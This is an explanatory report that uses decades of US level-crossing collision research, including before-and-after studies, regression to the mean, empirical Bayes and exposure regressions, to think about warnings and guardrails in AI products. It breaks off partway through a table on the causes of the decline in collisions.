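# What level-crossing collisions suggest about warnings and automated safeguards in AI systems

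## How level crossings and AI products warn or intervene

A level crossing, called a grade crossing in the United States, is a place where a road and a railway cross at the same height. Trains need a long distance to stop, so they almost never give way, and safety depends on road users keeping off the tracks when one is coming. The authorities can put up a sign and rely on drivers to look out for trains, or they can install equipment that detects an approaching train and flashes lights, rings a bell or lowers an arm across the road. Signs are cheaper but prevent fewer collisions.

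Companies that sell AI products, such as chatbots and coding assistants, have a similar choice. They can display a notice that the assistant makes mistakes and trust people to check its answers, or they can build software that detects a dangerous request and intervenes. This report compares crossings with AI products because crossings have half a century of collision research behind them, while most AI products have been in use for only a few years. How much that research can teach us about AI depends partly on which devices we compare, so it helps to know how each one works.

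The United States has more than 200,000 level crossings, according to the Association of American Railroads, a trade body. In 2024, 2,264 collisions at these crossings killed 263 people and injured 768, according to federal figures in *Collisions & Casualties by Year* (2025), a table from the rail-safety charity Operation Lifesaver. *Train crossings continued to kill Missourians in 2025*, a local television report by ABC 17 News based on US Department of Transportation data, gives more than 2,000 incidents, 268 deaths and 686 injuries nationwide for 2025. Its 2024 counts of incidents, deaths and injuries each differ from the charity's by one to three, probably because the government updates its database every month.

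In 1981 the country had 9,461 crossing collisions and 728 deaths. By 2024 collisions had fallen by 76% and deaths by 64%, so a collision had become more likely to kill, with one death for every 9 collisions compared with one for every 13 in 1981. Most of the fall in collisions came before 2009, and the yearly count has since stayed between about 1,900 and 2,300. The totals alone cannot show how much of the fall came from better warning devices.

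### Crossings with signs only

A passive crossing has only fixed signs and road markings. The Federal Railroad Administration, the US rail-safety regulator, classes a crossing as passive if no device there starts working when a train approaches. The basic device is the crossbuck, an X-shaped sign beside the track. A driver usually passes an advance warning sign, and often road markings, before reaching it. Some passive crossings also have a stop sign or a give-way sign ("yield" in the United States). The Institute of Transportation Engineers says the word "passive" refers to the message remaining constant over time. A crossbuck looks the same whether or not a train is coming.

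The driver therefore has to detect any approaching train. This means noticing the sign, slowing down, looking both ways along the track, judging the train's speed and deciding whether there is time to cross. A stop sign makes it easier to look for trains but doesn't detect them.

Engineers call the length of track a driver needs to see the clearing sight distance. The US Federal Highway Administration's *Chapter 1. Introduction*, which contains the glossary of its handbook on crossings, bases this distance on the train's speed and the road vehicle's acceleration. Suppose a loaded lorry needs 12 seconds to pull away and fully clear the rails. A train at 60 miles per hour covers 88 feet a second, so the lorry driver needs to see more than 1,050 feet of track in each direction. A bend, a row of trees or fog can block that view, but the sign will look the same.

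The Federal Highway Administration advises that every crossing should have at least passive devices, and a crossing with lights keeps its crossbuck. However, American practice leaves out stop and give-way signs where there are active devices. A permanent instruction to stop would make little sense next to lights that stay dark when no train is near.

### How a crossing detects a train

An active crossing has lights, bells or gates that an approaching train sets off. The usual detector is a track circuit, which uses the two rails as electrical wires. The Federal Highway Administration's *Chapter 2. Engineered Treatments*, from the same handbook, describes the basic version, in which a power supply at one end of a stretch of track sends current through the rails to a relay (an electrically operated switch) at the other end. When a train enters that stretch, its wheels and axles connect the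 two rails, and the current flows through them instead of the relay. The relay loses power and opens, which starts the warning.

Some railways use axle counters instead. A sensor at each end of the section counts passing axles, and the system treats the section as occupied until as many axles have left as entered.

A broken rail cuts off the current in a track circuit, just as a train does, so the relay opens and the lights come on. Engineers call this fail-safe design, meaning that when something breaks, the system goes to a state they know to be safe. This occasionally causes a false activation, in which the lights flash and no train comes. The lights themselves do not fail safe when they lose power. They are dark most of the time, so a crossing without power looks the same as a crossing without a train, and the lights have a backup battery for this reason. A gate arm fails in the lowered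 position.

US rules require at least 20 seconds of warning before the train arrives. A basic track circuit detects only that a train is there and moving, not its speed. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science and engineering, explain that designers therefore have to make the circuit long enough for the fastest train on the line. A train at 60 miles per hour covers 1,760 feet in 20 seconds. A freight train at 15 miles per hour takes 80 seconds to cover the same distance, and drivers wait at the flashing lights the whole time.

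Newer equipment gives a constant warning time by measuring the train's speed and distance and starting the warning when the train is a chosen number of seconds away. If the train stops short of the road or backs away, the lights go off. The Federal Highway Administration notes that the calculation uses the train's speed as it enters the circuit, so a train that then speeds up will arrive sooner than predicted.

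### From flashing lights to a bridge

When the warning starts, two red lamps, side by side, flash alternately between 35 and 65 times a minute. A bell may also ring, mostly for pedestrians and cyclists. If the crossing has a gate, its arm begins to fall at least three seconds after the lights start and must be fully down at least five seconds before the train arrives. It stays down until the train has passed.

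Twenty seconds is a minimum. Engineers add a second for every 10 feet of crossing length beyond 35 feet, so a 75-foot crossing, perhaps with several tracks, would get 24 seconds. They may add more where long lorries, school buses or many pedestrians use the road.

Many crossings have lights but no gate. The Federal Railroad Administration's online toolkit page *Flashing-lights signal* describes a device that flashes to warn road users when the system detects a train. At these crossings, no barrier blocks the tracks for a driver who misses the lights or sees them and keeps going.

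The ordinary automatic gate adds an obstacle, but it blocks only part of the road. On a two-way street, there is one arm on each side of the tracks, and each covers only the lanes leading towards the crossing. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Automatic gates* lists as a drawback that some drivers go round the lowered arm where the road has no central divider.

Closing the whole road takes four arms, with entrance gates across the lanes that lead to the tracks and exit gates across the lanes that lead away. Exit gates can trap a car that is already on the tracks, so they come down later than entrance gates, and some installations use a detector to adjust them when a vehicle is still inside. The Federal Railroad Administration cites a Californian commuter railway's rule that allows exit gates only after every other way of stopping people from driving around the entrance gates has failed.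 Another type, the barrier gate, is built to stop a vehicle that drives into it.

The strongest safeguard is grade separation, which uses a bridge or an underpass to keep the road and railway from meeting, so no warning is needed.

### The corresponding measures in AI products

AI companies have nothing as uniform as the crossbuck, but one can arrange their measures in much the same order.

The mildest intervention is a static warning, which every user sees regardless of what they are doing. A familiar example is the small line under a chat box saying that the assistant can make mistakes. The same line appears whether the user asks for the capital of Peru or how much paracetamol to give a toddler.

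A triggered warning appears only when the system detects a risk. For example, if an office worker pastes a customer's card number into a chatbot, a notice might warn that the message seems to contain payment details. The worker can close the notice and send the message anyway.

At the next level of intervention, the product withholds what the user asked for. For example, a user who requests an email that impersonates a bank to get the reader's password doesn't receive one. This can happen in two ways. In a refusal, the company has trained the model to turn down such requests. In a classifier block, a separate model scores the prompt, the reply or the whole conversation for risk, and the software withholds the answer if the score passes a threshold. It can be hard to tell from the outside which has happened.

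The classifier corresponds to the track circuit. It detects dangerous requests, and the company decides how the product responds, which may be to block the request or only show a notice. The company also sets the classifier's threshold. A low threshold catches more dangerous requests but also stops more harmless ones, such as a novelist's request for a convincing letter from a swindler. Such a false block is called over-refusal, and it corresponds to crossing lights that flash when no train is coming.

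Interruption and human escalation go further because the product stops the activity or hands it to a person. A bank's AI assistant might freeze a transfer that looks like a scam, keep it frozen even if the customer rewords the request, and put the customer through to a member of staff.

The last option is to remove the capability. An email assistant that can write drafts but cannot send them will never send the wrong message to the wrong person, even if the model makes an error or the user is careless.

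Refusals, blocks, interruptions and escalations count as automated safeguards because they work even if the user ignores them. The AI industry often calls them guardrails.

### Responding to danger and obstructing the user

Whether a device is passive or active is a separate question from whether it is a warning or a barrier. An active device responds to danger, while a barrier obstructs the user. Flashing lights at a level crossing are active because a train sets them off, but they only warn the user.

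| Level crossing | AI product | Responds to danger? | Obstructs the user? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed sign | Static warning | No | No |
| Flashing lights | Triggered warning | Yes | No |
| Half-width gate | Refusal or classifier block | Yes | Partly: drivers can go round, users can reword |
| Full closure of the road | Interruption or human escalation | Yes | Yes |
| Grade separation | Removal of the capability | No | A bridge does not; a missing capability does |

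The pairing is loose, and the bottom row fits worst. A bridge gets drivers across without obstructing anyone, but the email assistant without a send button obstructs its user every time, including the many times when the email is fine. Permanently closing the road would be a closer match. The AI equivalent of a bridge is probably something like a sandbox, a sealed-off copy of a computer in which a coding assistant can run its commands. The work still gets done, and a mistaken deletion destroys nothing of value.

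The second row matters most for interpreting the evidence. If lights without gates reduce collisions, then a well-timed warning helps on its own, and the comparable AI measure is the triggered warning. A study that groups lights and gates as "active devices" cannot separate the effect of the warning from the effect of blocking the road.

### How researchers count collisions

Collisions at any one crossing are rare. About 2,260 happen each year across 200,000 crossings, so the average crossing has one every 90 years or so. Researchers can't evaluate new lights by watching one crossing for a summer, so they pool data from many crossings and count in crossing-years. For example, fifty crossings observed for four years make 200 crossing-years.

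The effectiveness of a device is the percentage fall in collisions per crossing-year after its installation:

effectiveness = 100 × (1 − rate after ÷ rate before)

If a group of crossings had 12 collisions in 200 crossing-years with signs and 6 in 200 crossing-years with lights, the lights' effectiveness would be 50%. A negative figure would mean that collisions had become more frequent.

Crossings also vary widely in how much traffic they carry. A crossing's exposure, which is road vehicles per day multiplied by trains per day, is a rough measure of how many chances there are for a collision. A crossing on a suburban road with 2,000 cars and 10 trains a day has an exposure of 20,000, while one on a farm lane with 40 cars and 5 trains a day has an exposure of 200.

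Missouri's collision figures for 2025 are not enough to work out how much lights and gates reduce the risk to each car, because they include no traffic counts. The state had 34 crossing collisions, and ABC 17 News reported that half took place at active crossings and half at passive ones. Nearly half of the state's crossings are passive, so the number of collisions per crossing was about the same for both types. But many of the passive crossings are on quiet rural roads, and if fewer cars use them, the same number of collisions means a higher risk for each car. With only 17 collisions at each type, two or three more or fewer would also noticeably change the comparison.

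## Before-and-after studies of upgraded crossings

Researchers can avoid much of the traffic problem in Missouri's figures by comparing each crossing with itself. They count the collisions at a crossing while it has only signs, then count again after it gets lights. The bend in the track, the row of trees and most of the traffic stay the same, so if collisions fall sharply, the lights are the obvious explanation.

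### The 2,994 upgrades

In 1973 Congress gave the states the first federal money reserved for making crossings safer, and the US Department of Transportation wanted a way to decide where to spend it. Its planners built a computer model that needed, for each crossing, a forecast of collisions, the cost of each device, and the percentage of collisions the device would prevent. Their only source for the percentages was a 1974 study by the California Public Utilities Commission. Critics thought the Californian figures were too high, because crossings with lights had more collisions on average than crossings with crossbucks.

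The department therefore paid a contractor to work out new percentages from national records. In *The Effectiveness of Flashing Lights and Flashing Lights with Gates*, Morrissey (1980) matched a national inventory of crossings with the railways' accident reports for 1975 to 1978. The inventory listed 2,994 crossings that had received better devices in those four years. That was about half of the upgrades in the country, because many railways and states were slow to report changes.

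Each crossing contributed time to both sides of the comparison. A crossing that got its lights on the last day of 1976 supplied two crossing-years with signs and two with lights. Morrissey included the crossings that never had a collision, which matters because most of the crossings had none.

The 1,165 crossings that went from signs to flashing lights had 328 collisions in 2,539 crossing-years with signs, a rate of 0.129 a year, or about one collision per crossing every eight years. With lights, they had 96 collisions in 2,108 crossing-years, a rate of 0.046 a year, or one every 22 years. The lights' effectiveness, measured as the percentage fall in the collision rate, was 65%.

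Counts this small vary by chance, so Morrissey also calculated how far the 65% might be off. The standard error of the result is

R × √((Y₁ − A₁) ÷ (Y₁ × A₁) + (Y₂ − A₂) ÷ (Y₂ × A₂))

where R is the rate after divided by the rate before, A₁ and Y₁ are the collisions and crossing-years before, and A₂ and Y₂ are those after. For lights this comes to 0.353 × √(0.0027 + 0.0099), or about 4 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval reaches 1.96 standard errors either way, which gives 57% to 73%.

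Morrissey did the same for two other upgrades:

| Upgrade | Crossings | Before: collisions in crossing-years | After: collisions in crossing-years | Effectiveness (95% interval) | California, 1974 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signs to lights | 1,165 | 328 in 2,539 | 96 in 2,108 | 65% (57–73) | 64% |
| Signs to lights with gates | 985 | 485 in 2,380 | 50 in 1,551 | 84% (80–89) | 88% |
| Lights to lights with gates | 844 | 380 in 1,963 | 98 in 1,396 | 64% (56–71) | 66% |

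The Californian researchers had studied 1,552 crossings that the state upgraded between 1960 and 1970. Their figures, in the last column, all fall inside Morrissey's intervals, so the national data gave the critics little support.

Later American estimates were much the same. The Federal Railroad Administration still cites a 1985 analysis by Eck and Halkias for its figure of 69% fewer collisions with lights than with signs. Eck and Halkias used the same inventory and accident files as Morrissey, but separated single-track crossings from those with several tracks. For upgrades from signs to lights with gates, the Federal Railroad Administration cites a 2007 federal handbook's figure of 83% fewer collisions.

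Farr and Hitz (1985), in *Effectiveness of Motorist Warning Devices at Rail-Highway Crossings*, extended the federal data to 1980. They also found that ordinary stop signs, a much cheaper measure, reduced collisions by 35% on average. If that is right, a stop sign can achieve about half the reduction that lights do. But Keramati, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating The Effectiveness Of Safety Countermeasures At Highway-Rail At-Grade Crossings*, concluded from a statistical model of crash risk that adding stop signs to crossings with only crossbucks increases crashes. The effect of stop signs is therefore much less certain than the effect of lights.

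### How much the lights do without a gate

Adding lights to crossings with signs, and then adding gates, reduces collisions by roughly as much as going straight from signs to gates. Suppose a group of crossings with signs would have 100 collisions over some period. Installing lights prevents 65 of them. Adding gates then prevents 64% of the remaining 35, or about 22, for a total of 87. This is close to the 84% reduction that Morrissey measured at crossings that went straight from signs to gates. The Californian results match more closely. Reductions of 64% and then 66% combine to 88%, the same reduction the state's researchers found for the direct upgrade.

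So lights alone, which do not block anyone, provide about three quarters of the total reduction in collisions. Adding gates removes nearly two thirds of the collisions that remain.

This arithmetic combines percentages from different groups of crossings. The lit crossings that later got gates had 0.194 collisions a year beforehand, more than four times the rate at the signed crossings after they got lights. They were probably busier or more awkward, and a gate may help more there than at a quiet crossing where lights already work well. Morrissey's categories were also broad. The "flashing lights" group included bells, ordinary road traffic signals and wigwags, an old type of swinging signal. The passive group included crossings with a few kinds of sign and crossings with no device.

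Some of the 64% gain from gates could come from their value as a warning rather than from obstruction. The Federal Railroad Administration describes the gate as both a visual warning and a restriction. The arm has red and white stripes and at least three red lights of its own, so a driver who overlooked the flashing lamps at the roadside might still notice it coming down in front of the car. Because these studies count collisions, they can't separate drivers who noticed the arm from those who were merely blocked by it.

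### Bad luck before the upgrade

Before they got lights, the 1,165 signed crossings averaged 3.4 times as many collisions per crossing each year as signed crossings across the United States, which averaged 0.038. It makes sense for a state to spend its money on the worst crossings, but choosing them this way makes the 65% figure harder to trust.

A crossing's bad record is usually due to both danger and bad luck. The danger will still be there next year, but there is no reason to expect the bad luck to continue.

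An extreme example shows how much this can matter. Imagine 1,000 identical signed crossings, each averaging one collision every ten years. Over two years they will have about 200 collisions in total. By chance, about 819 crossings will have none, 164 will have one, and 17 will have two or more. Now suppose the state paints the signposts blue at the 181 crossings that had a collision, and the paint has no effect on safety. Their average rate is unchanged, so they will have about 36 collisions over the next two years, 82% fewer than the 200 they had before.

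Statisticians call this regression to the mean. The Federal Highway Administration warns that authorities generally choose sites for treatment because of a high accident count, so a simple before-and-after comparison is likely to overestimate the treatment's effect. The confidence interval doesn't correct for this, because it accounts for chance in the counts but not for how the states picked the crossings. In the blue-paint example, including more crossings would narrow the interval without correcting the wrong answer.

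*Evaluating Safety Countermeasures at Highway-Railway Grade Crossings* (Zayandehroodi, Mojaradi and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2015 experiment in which Sacchi and Sayed compared three methods of estimating the effect of a hypothetical treatment. All three methods, including the simple comparison, gave reasonable answers when they picked the sites at random, but the simple comparison did worse than the most elaborate method when they picked sites with abnormally many crashes.

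Morrissey's crossings were certainly a less extreme case than the blue posts. The 1,165 crossings had 328 collisions before the upgrades, so at least 837 had none in that period, and the states cannot have chosen only places with a recent collision. They may have considered traffic, train speeds, poor views of the track or collisions from before 1975. A high collision rate caused by heavy traffic is real and lasting. Nationally, crossings with lights had nearly seven times the exposure of crossings with signs, so the authorities clearly put lights on busier roads.

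The delay between choosing a crossing and installing its lights would also help. If a state chose a crossing in 1975 because of its record up to then, and the lights went up in 1977, the collisions in between had no influence on the choice, so bad luck would no longer inflate their number. Morrissey had dates only for the upgrades, not for the decisions, so we can't tell how many of the crossing-years fell between the two.

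### The empirical Bayes correction

Researchers need to know how many collisions the upgraded crossings would have had if they had kept their signs. The simple method assumes the number would have stayed the same. In *How to Estimate the Safety of Rail-Highway Grade Crossings*, Hauer and Persaud (1987) argued that the estimates of effectiveness then in use were incorrect. They proposed combining a crossing's own accident history with information about what causes collisions, such as the number of trains and vehicles, the type of warning device and the layout.

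This approach is known as empirical Bayes. In its usual form, the estimate for a crossing is a weighted average:

expected collisions = w × average for similar crossings + (1 − w) × collisions at this crossing

The weight w depends on how much similar crossings really differ from one another:

w = mean ÷ (mean + variance)

Here the mean and the variance describe the long-run collision numbers of similar crossings, with chance variation removed. If all similar crossings are equally dangerous, the variance is zero and w is 1. Any difference between a crossing's own record and the mean is then due to chance, and the record gets no weight in the formula, which would have given the right answer for the blue posts. If similar crossings differ a lot, w is small and the record gets most of the weight.

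Suppose that crossings with a certain amount of traffic average 0.2 collisions in four years, and that their true numbers have a variance of 0.04. Then w is 0.2 ÷ 0.24, or 0.83. If one of these crossings had two collisions in the last four years, its estimate is 0.83 × 0.2 + 0.17 × 2, or about 0.5. That is two and a half times the group's average, but a quarter of the crossing's recorded count.

Suppose a state installs lights at 100 such crossings, and they have 20 collisions in the following four years. That is 60% fewer than the 50 expected without the lights, but a comparison with the 200 collisions before installation would make the reduction look like 90%.

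A longer record gets more weight, because a run of bad luck rarely lasts for decades. Over 20 years, the mean and variance in this example would both be 1, so w would fall to 0.5.

Zayandehroodi and colleagues point out that researchers using this method should have traffic figures for every year of the study, which the American and Canadian crossing databases lack. The method also depends on choosing comparison crossings that are similar to the upgraded ones. If the upgraded crossings have a blocked view of the track and the comparison crossings do not, the formula will count some real danger as chance and correct too much.

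### What is left of the 65 percent

The correction can change the result for lights considerably. If similar crossings averaged 0.08 collisions a year and w was 0.8, the estimate for Morrissey's crossings would be 0.8 × 0.08 + 0.2 × 0.129, or 0.09 collisions a year. If 0.09 was the true rate with signs, the fall to 0.046 was 49%, not 65%.

The figure of 0.09 is only an illustration. Morrissey did not publish the traffic at the selected crossings, which one would need to know what was normal for places like them. But it is easy to see how the answer changes with the assumption:

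| True yearly rate with signs | Collisions to expect in 2,539 crossing-years | Effectiveness of lights |
|---|---|---|
| 0.129 (as recorded) | 328 | 65% |
| 0.11 | 279 | 59% |
| 0.09 | 229 | 49% |
| 0.07 | 178 | 35% |
| 0.0455 | 116 | 0% |

For chance to explain the whole reduction, the true rate would have to be about 0.0455, only a fifth above the national average for signed crossings. About 212 of the 328 collisions would then have been due to chance, and the states would have been almost unable to tell a dangerous crossing from an ordinary one. That is hard to believe, because they were putting lights on busier roads. A reduction of between a third and two thirds seems much more likely than none.

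A state that paid for lights on the basis of the simple comparison would get about half the benefit it expected. Lights prevent one collision every 12 years at each crossing if the rate without them is 0.129 a year, but only one every 22 years if the rate is 0.09. The correction lowers the percentage reduction by a quarter, from 65% to 49%, but it lowers the number of collisions prevented by nearly half because there were fewer to prevent.

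The figures for gates need the same correction. The signed crossings that went straight to gates had 0.204 collisions a year beforehand, more than five times the national average, and the lit crossings that got gates had nearly twice the average for lit crossings. If bad luck inflated the earlier collision rates in all three groups by the same proportion as in the 0.09 case, the 84% reduction from replacing signs with gates becomes 77%, and the 64% reduction from adding gates to lights becomes 48%. Lights alone would still provide most of the total reduction, 49 of 77 points. But the crossings with the worst records may well have had the most bad luck, in which case the signs-to-gates figure would need a larger correction.

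### Other changes over the same years

Anything else that made crossings safer between the two periods will also look like an effect of the lights. Morrissey had no comparison group of crossings that kept their signs, so the method could not correct for a general trend. The Federal Railroad Administration reports that crossing accidents nationwide fell every year from 1978 to 1983, by nearly half in total. Morrissey's records stop at the end of 1978, before almost all of that decline, while Farr and Hitz's records run to 1980 and include some of it.

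The short observation period is another limit. Morrissey's data cover four years at each crossing, and the crossings that got lights had them for less than two of those years on average. A study this short would overstate the long-term benefit if drivers pay more attention to new lights than to familiar ones, and understate it if drivers need time to get used to them.

### Agreement between studies, and where lights work best

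Ezra Hauer, one of the two engineers who had called the old estimates incorrect, later used studies of replacing crossbucks with flashing lights to compare research methods. In *Cause, effect and regression in road safety* (2010), he judged the before-and-after studies of this upgrade "very consistent", but described the results as "all over the place" when researchers compared different crossings at one point in time and adjusted for their differences.

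The consistency is reassuring about the arithmetic, but it is little help in judging whether regression to the mean affected the results. Morrissey, Eck and Halkias, and Farr and Hitz all used the same federal files, so they partly counted the same collisions. California's data were separate, but if California also chose crossings with bad records, regression to the mean would make its figures too high as well, and the two sets would agree even though both were wrong.

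Hauer himself complained that the results do not apply to specific conditions, which limits their practical use. An engineer with money for one set of lights may have to choose between a crossing where trees hide the train until the last moment and one on an open plain where drivers can see it from a mile away. Lights might prevent 80% of collisions at one and 30% at the other, and an average of 65% would not help the engineer choose. Empirical Bayes removes much of the bias from the average but still produces an average, so it does not solve this problem.

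Canadian researchers have tried to deal with both problems. Park and Saccomanno (2007), in *Reducing Treatment Selection Bias for Estimating Treatment Effects Using Propensity Score Method*, addressed the bias that arises from how authorities choose crossings to upgrade. A propensity score is the estimated probability that a crossing with certain characteristics would get an upgrade. Researchers compare upgraded crossings with others that had similar scores but kept their old devices, so a busy crossing with fast trains is compared with another like it. Park and Saccomanno applied this method to Canadian crossings and concluded that it reduced the bias, though they wanted further tests. The method can only balance recorded characteristics. If an inspector recommended lights because of a near miss that never reached the database, the score will not reflect it.

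Park's doctoral thesis, *Estimating Effectiveness of Countermeasures Based on Multiple Sources* (2007), addressed the problem that collisions at any one crossing are too rare to judge it by. It combined the findings of earlier studies with models fitted to local Canadian data to produce a range of likely effects with a probability for each. This shows decision-makers the uncertainty that a single percentage would hide. However, if the earlier studies overstated the effect because of regression to the mean, some of that error will carry over into the combined estimate, especially where local data are sparse.

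More recently, Zayandehroodi and colleagues have described attempts to use machine learning to find where each device works best. In one, a program groups similar crossings, and the researchers estimate the effects of gates, lights, bells and crossbucks separately within each group. This directly addresses Hauer's complaint. But smaller groups contain fewer collisions, so each estimate is less certain, and the models can be hard to interpret.

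These methods have been slow to change official practice. According to Safe Home Alabama's *Assessing Safety Effectiveness of Treatments and Technologies at Highway-Rail Grade Crossings*, an undated page on a state road-safety website, state transport departments use various methods that rest on early data, and none is widely accepted. The Federal Railroad Administration notes that modern signals use LEDs, which drivers can see from further away and from wider angles than the old bulbs. Lights installed today may therefore work better than the ones Morrissey counted, even if the 65% figure overstated how well those older lights worked.

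## Comparisons across whole rail networks

Before-and-after studies cover only the crossings that a state chose to upgrade. Researchers can study far more collisions by comparing every crossing in the country at one time, or by following whole states over several decades. But crossings with lights differ from crossings with signs in many other ways, and the results depend heavily on how researchers adjust for these differences.

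### More collisions at crossings with lights

In 1978 the average American crossing with only signs had 0.038 collisions a year, according to national figures that Morrissey collected. The average crossing with flashing lights had 0.110, and the average crossing with gates had 0.088. Taken at face value, these rates would mean that installing lights nearly triples the risk of a collision. This pattern had made critics doubt the Californian results.

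Most of the explanation is traffic. Authorities put lights and gates where there are many cars and many trains:

| Device | Road vehicles a day | Trains a day | Exposure | Collisions per crossing-year | Yearly collisions per million units of exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signs | 948 | 5.4 | 5,120 | 0.038 | 7.4 |
| Lights | 3,566 | 9.6 | 34,234 | 0.110 | 3.2 |
| Gates | 4,445 | 19.6 | 87,122 | 0.088 | 1.0 |

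Gated crossings had 2.3 times as many collisions as signed crossings, but 17 times the exposure. Dividing collisions by exposure reverses the order. Per unit of exposure, crossings with lights had 57% fewer collisions than signed crossings, and gated crossings had 86% fewer.

Morrissey also pointed out that the states had upgraded unusually dangerous crossings. Even with their new lights, these crossings had more collisions than the average signed crossing. A crossing can become much safer and still have a worse record than a quiet farm crossing that never had lights.

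The exposure figures are rough, because Morrissey multiplied the average number of vehicles by the average number of trains. If one crossing has 100 cars and 2 trains a day, and another has 1,900 cars and 10 trains, their exposures are 200 and 19,000, which average 9,600. Multiplying the averages, 1,000 cars and 6 trains, gives only 6,000. If busy roads tend to cross busy railways, the exposure figures in the table are too low, possibly by a different proportion for each device.

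### The same comparison forty years later

The 57% and 86% are close to the 65% and 84% from the before-and-after studies, and newer data show larger differences. *A New Model for Highway-Rail Grade Crossing Accident Prediction and Severity* (Brod and Gillen, 2020) covers 105,377 public crossings with usable traffic records. These crossings had 8,467 accidents from 2014 to 2018, or about one per crossing every 62 years. Per unit of exposure, crossings with lights had 73% less risk than crossings with signs, and gated crossings had 63% less risk than crossings with lights. Gated crossings therefore had 90% less risk than crossings with signs.

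Brod and Gillen were working for the Federal Railroad Administration, which wanted to replace the formulas that American authorities had used since the late 1980s to rank crossings by risk. Signs, lights and gates each had a separate formula, and the results were sometimes inconsistent. For example, at a crossing with an exposure of 1,000 and trains at up to 79 miles per hour, the formulas predicted more accidents with a gate than with lights alone.

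In the new data, risk per unit of exposure was about a third higher at crossings with stop signs than at crossings with crossbucks (1.479 compared with 1.122 on Brod and Gillen's scale). Authorities may put stop signs where drivers have a poor view of the track, so this does not prove that the signs cause collisions. But it is hard to reconcile with the 35% reduction that Farr and Hitz reported in 1985.

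To allow for more than traffic, Brod and Gillen fitted a regression, a formula that estimates how collisions vary with each characteristic of a crossing while the others stay the same. Besides the warning device, theirs included exposure, road traffic, the maximum speed of trains, the type of road surface at the crossing, and whether the area was urban or rural. The main part has the form

expected collisions = e^(a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …)

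where each x is a characteristic and each b is a coefficient that Brod and Gillen estimated from the data. Because the coefficients are in an exponent, each one multiplies the expected number of collisions. The coefficient for lights is −0.285, and e^−0.285 is 0.75, so a crossing with lights should have 25% fewer collisions than a similar crossing with signs. The coefficient for gates is −0.858, which means 58% fewer collisions than with signs.

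Most crossings had no collision in the five years, so the regression allows the counts to vary more than they would by chance alone. It also assigns each crossing a probability p of having practically no risk, and multiplies the expected collisions by 1 − p. This probability is higher where few trains run.

| Comparison | Lights against signs | Gates against lights | Gates against signs |
|---|---|---|---|
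| Per unit of exposure, 1978 | 57% fewer | 69% fewer | 86% fewer |
| Per unit of exposure, 2014–2018 | 73% fewer | 63% fewer | 90% fewer |
| Regression, 2014–2018 | 25% fewer | 44% fewer | 58% fewer |

The effect of lights is much smaller in the regression, and chance cannot explain the difference. The regression's 95% confidence interval for lights runs from about 17% to 32%, far below the 73% from the before-and-after studies. The regression also attributes a larger share of the total reduction to the gate. Lights alone provided about three quarters of the reduction in the before-and-after studies, but they provide less than half in the regression (25 of 58 percentage points). If the regression is right, a warning without a barrier reduces collisions much less than the older studies suggested.

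### What goes wrong when researchers divide by traffic

Comparing rates per unit of exposure is fair only if collisions rise in proportion to traffic, and they seem to rise much more slowly. In one illustration, Brod and Gillen used an elasticity of 0.35, taken from the old formulas and a first look at their data, which makes collisions proportional to exposure to the power 0.35. Doubling the exposure would then add only 27% to the number of collisions, and 17 times the exposure would multiply it by 2.7.

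One likely reason is that when the first car stops for a train, it blocks the cars behind it from reaching the tracks, so extra traffic mostly makes the queue longer. Drivers may also be more careful at a crossing where they often see trains.

This slow rise makes busy crossings look safe even if they have no better protection. If E is the exposure and k is a constant, then

collisions per unit of exposure = k × E^0.35 ÷ E = k × E^−0.65

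If one crossing has 17 times the exposure of another, its collision rate per unit of exposure will be 17^−0.65, or 0.16, times the other's. It will look 84% safer even if both crossings have the same crossbuck. Gated crossings in 1978 had 17 times the exposure of signed crossings and looked 86% safer, so dividing by exposure could by itself have produced nearly all of that difference.

The 1978 figures show how much depends on the power one chooses. Starting from the 0.038 collisions at the average signed crossing, we can calculate how many collisions signed crossings would have had with the traffic of the other two groups, and then compare this with the actual rates of 0.110 and 0.088:

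| Power of exposure | Expected with signs, at the traffic of lit crossings | Apparent effect of lights | Expected with signs, at the traffic of gated crossings | Apparent effect of gates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.254 | 57% fewer | 0.647 | 86% fewer |
| 0.75 | 0.158 | 30% fewer | 0.318 | 72% fewer |
| 0.5 | 0.098 | 12% more | 0.157 | 44% fewer |
| 0.35 | 0.074 | 49% more | 0.102 | 14% fewer |

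The same collision data can make lights look either very effective or harmful, so collision rates per unit of exposure are weak evidence that lights and gates work, however many crossings the data cover.

The bottom row is not evidence that lights cause collisions. Crossings with lights probably had faster trains, more tracks or worse views than the average crossing with signs, and this calculation doesn't adjust for those differences. The power of 0.35 may also be too low. Brod and Gillen warn that the traffic counts in the national inventory are often out of date, and random errors in a measurement usually make its estimated effect too small.

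Brod and Gillen's regression avoids the main mistake because they estimated the effect of traffic from the data instead of assuming that collisions rise in proportion to it. They found that with ten times as many cars, expected collisions only about double. This probably explains much of the gap between 73% and 25%.

However, a regression can only adjust for recorded factors. Brod and Gillen had no measure of how far drivers can see along the track, and a poor view is a good reason to install lights. Their regression may therefore compare a crossing with lights on a blind bend with one that has only signs, the same traffic and the same train speed, but sits on an open plain. That would make lights, and possibly gates, look less effective than they are.

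The regression also has few similar crossings to compare at the extremes of traffic, because nearly all the quietest crossings have signs and nearly all the busiest have gates. Its estimates of the effect of adding a gate on a farm lane or removing one from a main road therefore depend mostly on the shape of the formula.

The before-and-after studies probably overstate the effect of lights because of regression to the mean, while this regression analysis probably understates it. The true reduction is most likely between 25% and 65%.

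Other regressions do little to narrow that range. In *Cause, effect and regression in road safety*, Hauer found their results for lights so inconsistent that he could not tell whether the method had failed or lights really do work much better in some places than in others. Different researchers also include different variables, so Hauer argued that one regression cannot confirm or refute another, a situation he called "deeply troubling". A second regression that found a 25% reduction would be reassuring only if it had allowed for the same variables.

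### Why American collisions fell by three quarters

Comparing states over time avoids some of these problems and shows how much lights and gates contributed to the long decline in American collisions. Mok and Savage (2005), in *Why has Safety Improved at Rail-Highway Grade Crossings?*, studied 49 states from 1975 to 2001. In that period, annual collisions between trains and motor vehicles at public crossings fell from 10,971 to 2,695, and annual deaths in those collisions fell from 786 to 315.

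Crossing lights, safer cars and public education all spread over the same decades, so a researcher with only one national total for each year can't separate their effects. But states changed at different times and speeds. If collisions fell faster in states that were adding lights faster, after allowing for other changes, the lights probably caused some of the decline. Mok and Savage fitted a regression to 1,323 observations, one for each state in each year.

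They then used the regression to divide up the decline. The percentages below are shares of all the reductions added together:

| Cause | Change in yearly collisions | Share | Change in yearly deaths | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safer roads and driving in general | −3,913 | 41% | −305 | 33% |
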